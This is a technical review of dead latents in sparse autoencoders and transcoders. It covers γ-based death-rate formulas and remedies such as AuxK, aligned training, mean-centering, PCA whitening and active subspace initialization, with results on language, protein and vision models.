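A transcoder is like an SAE, but it reads the input of a model's MLP block and predicts the block's output. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on all 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, with 32,768 latents per layer. On each token, their method keeps the 360 latents with the largest outputs across all layers, so the number per layer can vary.

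Their version of AuxK selects dead latents in the same way. It ranks all dead latents by pre-activation times decoder length, measured across every layer the latent writes to. It then trains the top 360 to reconstruct the errors in all the layers together. A latent counts as dead after 250 steps without firing, or about 8.2 million tokens.

| Transcoder | Active latents per token | Variance unexplained | Dead latents |
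|---|---|---|---|
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% |
| JumpReLU with Anthropic's 2025 loss | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% |

Sharing the budget barely changed the overall death rate, although the last layer averaged only 0.9 active latents per token and layer 16 averaged 14.4. Zhuo and colleagues did not report death rates for individual layers or test TopK without AuxK. They started with 3,600 active latents and lowered the number to 360 over the first quarter of training, which may have kept some latents alive.

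The JumpReLU result is weaker evidence against Anthropic's loss than it looks, because Zhuo and colleagues did not test the full 2025 recipe. Their transcoders have no biases, so they could not use Anthropic's bias initialization. With their random weights and low starting thresholds, roughly half of the 1.2 million latents would initially fire on an input, far more than the target of 360. They also used a different sparsity penalty and raised its coefficient over a quarter of the run instead of all of it. They found that many latents died if the number of active ones fell too quickly.

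The JumpReLU transcoder was still useful despite its dead latents. When Zhuo and colleagues traced how Qwen3-8B produced its answers to 100 prompts, the share of influence that passed only through latents was 59% with JumpReLU, 62% with TopK across layers and 58% with TopK within each layer. JumpReLU may have scored slightly higher than TopK within each layer because it had more latents active.

### Aligned training

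Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, report almost no dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss. Their method requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one:

wᵢ·dᵢ = 1

They call this dot product the alignment score. If an input is a multiple of the decoder vector, say 3dᵢ, and the biases are zero, a latent with a score of 1 has an activation of 3 and reconstructs the input perfectly. In ordinary SAEs, the scores form two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. Latents with low scores tended to be harder to interpret, although the correlation was modest (0.32). Bricken and colleagues used the same dot product in 2023 to help identify the ultralow density cluster.

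To enforce the constraint, training adjusts a free vector aᵢ and computes the encoder vector from it:

wᵢ = aᵢ + dᵢ (1 − aᵢ·dᵢ) / ‖dᵢ‖²

The correction adds to aᵢ whatever multiple of the decoder vector brings the score to 1. The first section's dead latent had the encoder vector (−0.6, −0.8) and the decoder vector (0, 1), which gives a score of −0.8. If aᵢ is that encoder vector, the formula adds 1.8 times the decoder vector and produces (−0.6, 1). On the input (0, 2), the latent now has an activation of 2 and reconstructs the input perfectly.

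Transposed initialization starts every latent with a score of 1 if the decoder vectors have length one, but ordinary training can change that score. Aligned training keeps it fixed while still letting a latent's encoder and decoder vectors differ. Brzozowski and Chung also tested weight tying, which makes the two vectors equal, and found that it reduced the number of dead latents but gave worse reconstructions than aligned training.

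The experiments covered SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, trained on layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B using 50 million tokens. With ordinary training, about 20% of the latents in the narrowest ReLU SAEs were dead. Aligned training reduced this share to nearly zero on both models and improved reconstruction. It had a similar effect on TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with 65,000 latents on Gemma, and in a run with 500 million tokens.

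The method also worked with p-annealing, a sparsity penalty that gradually changes from L1 toward a count of active latents. With p-annealing alone, about 73% of latents stayed alive in the narrowest Pythia SAEs, but adding the constraint kept nearly all of them alive.

The constraint stops training from silencing a latent by shrinking its encoder vector to zero or by turning that vector directly away from the decoder vector. A latent can still die because its bias is free to change, although Brzozowski and Chung argue that the constraint prevents death "structurally". In the example above, a bias of −3 would silence the latent on the input (0, 2). If the latent's pre-activation were negative on every input, it would again get no gradient.

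The size of the benefit depends on the baseline. A death rate of 20% is high for such a narrow SAE on a language model, since Anthropic had reported less than 1% with its April 2024 recipe. The ReLU experiments did not compare aligned training with resampling or Anthropic's 2025 loss, so they don't show that it beats a well-tuned alternative. Brzozowski and Chung also don't say how long a latent had to go without firing to count as dead, and they note that they tested only two model families. On a test of whether SAEs can separate a person's profession from their gender, ordinary training did slightly better on Gemma at an L0 of 110 or less, while aligned training did better at higher values.

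### Optimizers and schedules for k

Researchers at EleutherAI have informally reported fixing dead latents by replacing Adam with the Muon or Signum optimizer, or by gradually lowering k. Signum uses only the sign of each weight's averaged gradient, so weak and strong gradients produce equally large steps. Muon adjusts the update to a whole weight matrix so that a few strong directions don't dominate it. Either optimizer could help latents that get weak gradients, but a latent with no gradient would still need another way to recover.

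Gradually lowering k during training is the TopK equivalent of gradually raising an L1 penalty. A high k at the start lets more latents fire and learn a direction before competition to be among the k active latents becomes severe.

There is little published evidence for these remedies. EleutherAI's researchers did not report death rates with and without them. In a small experiment that stacked several sparse layers, dead latents still accumulated with Muon, but slightly lowering the learning rate reduced them to about 3%. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) also uses Muon and reports that it sometimes converged up to five times faster than Adam, but this speedup does not show how many latents Muon kept alive.

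## Activations that leave most latents dead from the start

Simon and colleagues found that on some models nearly all SAE latents are dead before the first training step, whereas most remedies assume that latents die during training. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents and identical settings on language, vision, protein and genomic models. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein language model, over 80% of latents were dead in early layers and under 20% in later ones.

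Since the SAEs were the same, the cause had to be in the activations. In layers with high death rates, a few entries of the activation vector are large and nearly constant across inputs. Language models were the least affected, and Simon and colleagues trained an SAE with no dead latents on every language model they tried.

### How a large mean silences latents

Let μ be the mean activation vector. Before training, the biases in these SAEs are zero, so latent i has the pre-activation

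zᵢ = wᵢ·μ + wᵢ·(x − μ)

The term wᵢ·μ, the shift, is the same for every input. The rest, the signal, depends on what the input contains.

Suppose one entry of the activation vector is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. For a latent whose encoder vector has length one, the other entries contribute roughly ±1 to the pre-activation. A weight of −0.01 on the large entry shifts the pre-activation by −10, so the latent never fires, while a weight of +0.01 makes it fire on every input. Only latents with almost no weight on the large entry respond to the other entries.

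The dead latent in the two-neuron example has the same problem. If the inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally common, the mean is (1, 1). With the encoder vector (−0.6, −0.8), this mean produces a shift of −1.4, but the signal is only +0.2 on (2, 0) and −0.2 on (0, 2).

In a TopK SAE, a latent can also die with a positive pre-activation. The latents with the largest positive shifts have the highest pre-activations on nearly every input, so the same few fill the top k each time, and a latent with a smaller positive shift is never selected.

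### Predicting the death rate from γ

Simon and colleagues define outlier severity as

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry of the activation vector. A high γ means that the constant part of the activations is large compared with the part that varies.

They derive the initial death rate from γ in a few steps. If the encoder vectors are random directions in n dimensions, the shifts of different latents follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√n. The signal of a single latent varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√n. Over N inputs, the largest signal a latent gets is about C standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For 100,000 inputs, C is about 4.26. A latent is permanently negative if its shift is too low for even that signal to lift it above zero.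 The √n cancels, which leaves

P(permanently negative) = Φ(−C/γ)

To fire in a TopK SAE, a latent has to beat the kth-highest pre-activation instead of zero. When γ is high, that cutoff is almost the same on every input, and it lies t_k standard deviations up the bell curve of shifts, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/m) and m is the number of latents. This gives

P(never in the top k) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

which includes the permanently negative latents. With k = 64 and 8,192 latents, t_k is about 2.42.

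| γ | Permanently negative | Never in the top 64 | Latents that can fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 3% | about 7,900 |
| 8 | 30% | 97% | about 240 |
| 15 | 39% | 98% | about 130 |
| No upper limit | 50% | 99.2% | 64 |

(The TopK figure for γ = 1 is rough, because the formula becomes accurate only above a γ of about 3.)

Widening the SAE adds few working latents. At a γ of 8, the formula gives about 370 for an SAE with 131,072 latents, compared with 240 for one with 8,192. The formula depends on μ only through its length, so one entry with a mean of 1,000 has the same effect as ten with a mean of 316 each.

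### Tests on synthetic and real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on artificial data with 50 dimensions and 100 known directions, five of them active in each sample. They added a constant to one entry and varied the constant to produce values of γ from about 1 to 50. The death rate rose with γ throughout, and the share of permanently negative latents closely followed the formula. When they kept the mean fixed and varied σ, the results fell on the same curves, which is good evidence that the ratio itself matters.

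They measured γ and initial death rates on real activations for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between γ and the death rate (1 if the two orderings match exactly) was 0.82 for permanently negative latents and 0.89 for latents that never reached the top k. Layers of the same model are not independent data points, but the relationship also held within model families.

The formula tends to overestimate deaths when some inputs are far from typical. In one layer of ESM3, the largest signal was about 8 standard deviations instead of the expected 4.3, enough to activate many latents that the formula counts as dead. This may explain why only 83% of latents were dead at initialization on ESM3, while the formula gives 97% for its middle layer, where γ is about 8. On AlphaFold3, where γ is about 15, the formula and the measurement both give 98%.

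Anyone measuring γ should first rescale all inputs to a common length. An input's length multiplies all its pre-activations equally, so it can't change which latents rank highest, but it inflates σ. Without this rescaling, layers with a higher γ in the vision model DINOv3-7B appeared to have fewer dead latents.

A large mean activation can't explain why the death rate rose so steeply with width in Anthropic's SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet. These SAEs had no input bias to revive permanently negative latents, but the formula predicts the same share of such latents at any width, and all three SAEs were trained on the same layer.

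### Why training is slow to revive them

The share of dead latents can fall during training. Up to a third of latents start out dead in GPT-2's last layers, but SAEs trained on its middle layer ended with almost none. Simon and colleagues tracked this kind of recovery on artificial data with γ set to 20.

Outranked latents entered the top k within about 200,000 steps. At first, the latents with the largest shifts fire on every input and learn to reconstruct the mean. Their decoder vectors have length one, so they need very large activations to do this, which keeps the cutoff for the top k high. Once they have captured the mean, their activations shrink, the cutoff falls and other latents enter the top k. The timing was about the same when the shared bias b was frozen.

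However, the same downward pressure makes some latents permanently negative, so a latent that quickly stops being outranked has not always recovered. At a γ of 20, these new deaths offset about half of the revivals, and at 30 or more they offset nearly all of them. In one layer of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of outranked latents fell by 79 percentage points while the share of permanently negative ones rose by 76.

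Permanently negative latents can't revive until b learns the mean. At a γ of 5 or less, b had covered about 99% of the distance to the mean after 200,000 steps. At 20 it had covered about 90% after 2 million steps, and at 30 or more only 50% to 70%. At these highest values, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead when training ended.

The bias b learns the mean slowly for two reasons. Changing an encoder weight has more effect when the input it multiplies is large, while the effect of changing b doesn't depend on the size of the input. The live latents therefore learn the mean long before b does, which leaves little error for b to correct, and its gradient no longer points in a consistent direction. When Simon and colleagues froze the latents and trained only b, it reached 99% of the mean within about 120,000 steps, compared with 87% after a million steps of normal training.

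Recovery time also depends on the absolute size of the mean, which γ does not measure. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and SAEs trained on them start with about 98% of latents dead. But the mean's length is about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead for AlphaFold3, compared with 83% for ESM3. (The 72% quoted for AlphaFold3 comes from a comparison of SAEs with auxiliary losses.) At 0.001, the highest learning rate in these experiments, Adam moves an entry of b by about 100 in 100,000 steps. If a few entries hold most of AlphaFold3's mean, b would need tens of millions of steps to reach it.

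### What AuxK can rescue

AuxK gives no gradient to latents with negative pre-activations, but it could still have helped them indirectly by making b learn faster. Simon and colleagues tested this at five values of γ and found that b learned at the same pace with and without AuxK.

AuxK still reduced the number of permanently negative latents by preventing new ones. It gives outranked latents a gradient while the cutoff is falling, which helps them settle above zero instead of sliding below it. This prevented almost all new deaths up to a γ of about 20, but almost none at 30, where most of the permanently negative latents had been negative from the start.

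This account doesn't easily explain why, in an artificial test with a γ of 40, AuxK brought the number of dead latents close to zero after about 800,000 steps. In another test at the same γ, with a much wider SAE, more than 84% of latents stayed dead at all but the highest learning rate. Whether AuxK works probably depends on the SAE's width, the learning rate and the length of training, as well as on γ.

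AuxK works well when the activations have no large offset. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes an SAE trained on normalized activations from a physics model. Without AuxK, 286 latents were dead in the final run, and every nonzero AuxK weight the researchers tried reduced that number to zero. Simon and colleagues' account predicts this result if the normalization included subtracting the mean.

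### Mean-centering

The direct fix is to initialize b to μ, which makes the pre-activation wᵢ·(x − μ) and removes the shift. In the two-neuron example, setting b to (1, 1) changes the dead latent's pre-activations from −1.2 and −1.6 to +0.2 and −0.2, so the latent fires on one of the two inputs and gets a gradient.

Mean-centering reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, without any auxiliary loss. The advantage lasted through training. On the middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end with no remedy, about 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centering. Rescaling each input to a standard length also helped, probably because it reduces how far b has to move, and left about 20% dead. But the SAE trained on rescaled inputs recovered fewer biological concepts than the one with no remedy.

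Simon and colleagues counted concepts by checking how many of 187 annotations from a protein database at least one latent could predict well.

| Latents | Concepts without centering | Concepts with centering |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centered SAE outperformed an uncentered one four times as wide. Without centering, quadrupling the SAE's width added only 12 concepts, as one would expect if most of the extra latents were dead.

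Simon and colleagues also report that centering makes latents more monosemantic, meaning that each responds to more similar inputs. On ESM3, centering roughly doubled the number of latents that scored above 0.5 on their measure. But it more than tripled the number that scored above zero, from roughly 1,500 to about 5,000, so the share of these latents that scored above 0.5 fell. Centering therefore produced more good latents, but these figures aren't evidence that it improved the typical live latent.

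The best value for b is usually the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, so the name "mean-centering" is slightly misleading. A few inputs with very large activations can pull the ordinary mean far from the typical activation. In one layer of the vision model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents were dead at initialization without centering, 92% with the ordinary mean and none with the geometric median. On 15 of the 19 models, the choice made little difference.

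Bricken and colleagues had already initialized b at the geometric median in 2023, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did the same in the recipe that introduced AuxK. Simon and colleagues' uncentered SAEs omit this step, so the poor results for AuxK on proteins are for AuxK without it. Simon and colleagues add an explanation of when the step matters. On GPT-2 it makes almost no difference to the trained SAE, so someone who works only on such models could drop it without noticing.

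Anthropic's January 2025 recipe in the Transformer Circuits Thread drops it and starts the decoder bias at zero, although the encoder biases compensate for the shift in a different way.

Centering also helped ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. It cut the death rate of JumpReLU SAEs on the vision model DINOv2-L from 63% to zero. On AlphaFold3 and the genomic model Evo1, the centered JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents either, but only because more than 640 latents fired on each input, ten times the target.

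### When activations vary in only a few directions

In their paper, Simon and colleagues report that centering lowered the initial death rate on Evo1 from 96% to only 73%, and that about 58% of latents were still dead after training. They omitted this exception from their lay summary for the conference, which says centering eliminates death in every model they tested.

Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but 99% of their variance lies along four principal components, the perpendicular directions in which data vary most. Latents that point along these directions have pre-activations that vary widely, and they fill the top k on nearly every input. The other latents can have positive pre-activations but never rank in the top k. A milder version appears in the first layers of several protein and vision models, where 21% to 26% of latents were dead at initialization after centering.

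PCA whitening removes the imbalance. It rotates the centered activations so that each entry corresponds to one principal component, then divides each entry by its standard deviation:

y = D^(−1/2) Eᵀ(x − μ)

The columns of E are the principal components, and the diagonal matrix D holds their variances. After whitening, the activations vary equally in all directions, so no latent's direction gives it an advantage. Whitening reduced initial deaths to zero on every model in the study. Simon and colleagues also tried partial whitening on Evo1, and the death rate fell steadily as they increased the whitening strength, reaching zero at about 60% of full strength.

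The drawback is that training an SAE to reconstruct whitened activations gives a direction that barely varies in the original activations as much weight as one with a thousand times its variance, and some of the low-variance directions may be noise. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, avoid this by undoing the whitening before computing the reconstruction error, so the error keeps its original scale. The SAE's input and output are still whitened. Deaths at initialization depend only on the encoder's input, so this version should prevent them too.

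Sarawatula and Klindt studied the quality of latents and did not include the number of dead latents among their five measures. On Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, whitening raised the accuracy of single-latent classifiers from about 75% to 81%, but the variance explained by TopK SAEs fell from 84% to 79%. Whitening may therefore be worth using even where few latents die, if interpretability matters more than reconstruction.

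Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, propose removing only the largest principal component before training and adding it back to the output. In the middle layers of the ten language models they studied, this component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the change cut the error in all other directions by 34%. They wanted to make SAEs more reproducible and easier to evaluate, so it is an open question whether removing the component also prevents dead latents. The variance in their models often comes from a few tokens with huge activations, which rescaling inputs to a common length would shrink, but Evo1's variance remains concentrated even after rescaling.

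### Starting latents in the active subspace

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, change the SAE's starting weights and leave the data alone. They studied the output of attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. To measure how many directions the activations really use, they calculate an effective rank,

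exp(−Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the jth singular value (proportional to the standard deviation along the jth principal component) divided by the sum of all of them. Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10, and a single dominant one gives a value close to 1. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream.

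In a set of public SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, layers with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. Wang and colleagues don't claim to know why, and their results show that effective rank doesn't fully explain the differences between layers. On the residual stream, SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32 had 46% dead latents at layer 15 and 0.3% at layer 23, although the effective ranks are nearly identical (3,611 and 3,634).

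Their method, active subspace initialization, works as follows.

1. Subtract the mean from a batch of activations and find the principal components.
2. Keep the strongest ones, typically 768 of 4,096.
3. Choose random decoder vectors and project them onto the space that these components span.
4. Set each encoder vector equal to its decoder vector.

Training then proceeds normally and can move latents out of the subspace. A random direction has only about 19% of its squared length in the top 768 components, so without the projection most of a latent's weight is in directions along which the inputs vary relatively little. Projecting onto a random subspace instead made the SAEs worse.

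The table shows results for attention outputs, with 32,768 latents per SAE. Each cell gives the number of dead latents, followed by the normalized error.

| Layer | No remedy | AuxK | Active subspace initialization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 7 | 25,836 (0.329) | 98 (0.298) | 5,308 (0.289) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 16,144 (0.334) | 55 (0.322) | 4 (0.317) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 15,542 (0.213) | 332 (0.202) | 27 (0.201) |
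| Qwen3-8B, layer 26 | 16,286 (0.301) | 66 (0.281) | 566 (0.281) |

At layer 7, the SAE with active subspace initialization had over 5,000 more dead latents than the one with AuxK but reconstructed better. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern in their widest SAEs and concluded that the latents AuxK revives contribute little. Reviving latents also generally brings only modest gains. At layer 15, the new initialization nearly doubled the number of live latents but reduced the error by only 5%.

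With 1 million latents, 87% died without a remedy, and many still died with the new initialization alone. Adding the SparseAdam optimizer brought the share of dead latents below 1%. SparseAdam updates a latent's averages and weights only when the latent has a gradient, which avoids the oversized steps that ordinary Adam can take when a latent fires after a long inactive period.

Part of the benefit may come from removing the mean. Wang and colleagues' SAEs don't subtract a bias from the input, so the shifts that Simon and colleagues describe can affect them. An entry that is large but nearly constant contributes little variance, so the projection should remove most of the encoder's weight on it. Comparing the method with centering alone would show how much of the benefit comes from removing the mean.

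The method made little difference when L0 started high and fell during training, as in Anthropic's 2025 recipe, because latents drifted out of the subspace early in training. It also failed on Evo1, where a few components are much larger than the rest, even among the top 768. Simon and colleagues could lower the death rate there only by keeping one or two components, which starts every latent on the same line or plane.

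Simon and colleagues suggest centering by default and whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. They compute effective rank from variances instead of standard deviations, which gives lower values than Wang and colleagues' formula. The cutoff is cautious, since three of the eight models below it in their comparison had less than 3% of latents dead after centering alone.

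### Deaths that begin during training

Latents that are alive at the start can still die during training. Simon and colleagues trained a centered ReLU SAE on Stable Diffusion 3.5 that began with no dead latents, but a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of its latents. A learning rate that was too high had a similar effect on artificial data. They also warn that lowering k, the number of active latents, during training can kill latents, although EleutherAI's researchers had reported it as a remedy. The speed of the decrease may explain the difference, since Zhuo and colleagues lost many latents when they reduced the number of active ones too quickly.

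The formulas for γ therefore predict only deaths at initialization. Simon and colleagues tested them mainly on TopK SAEs and the residual stream, and don't know why some models develop much larger offsets than others.
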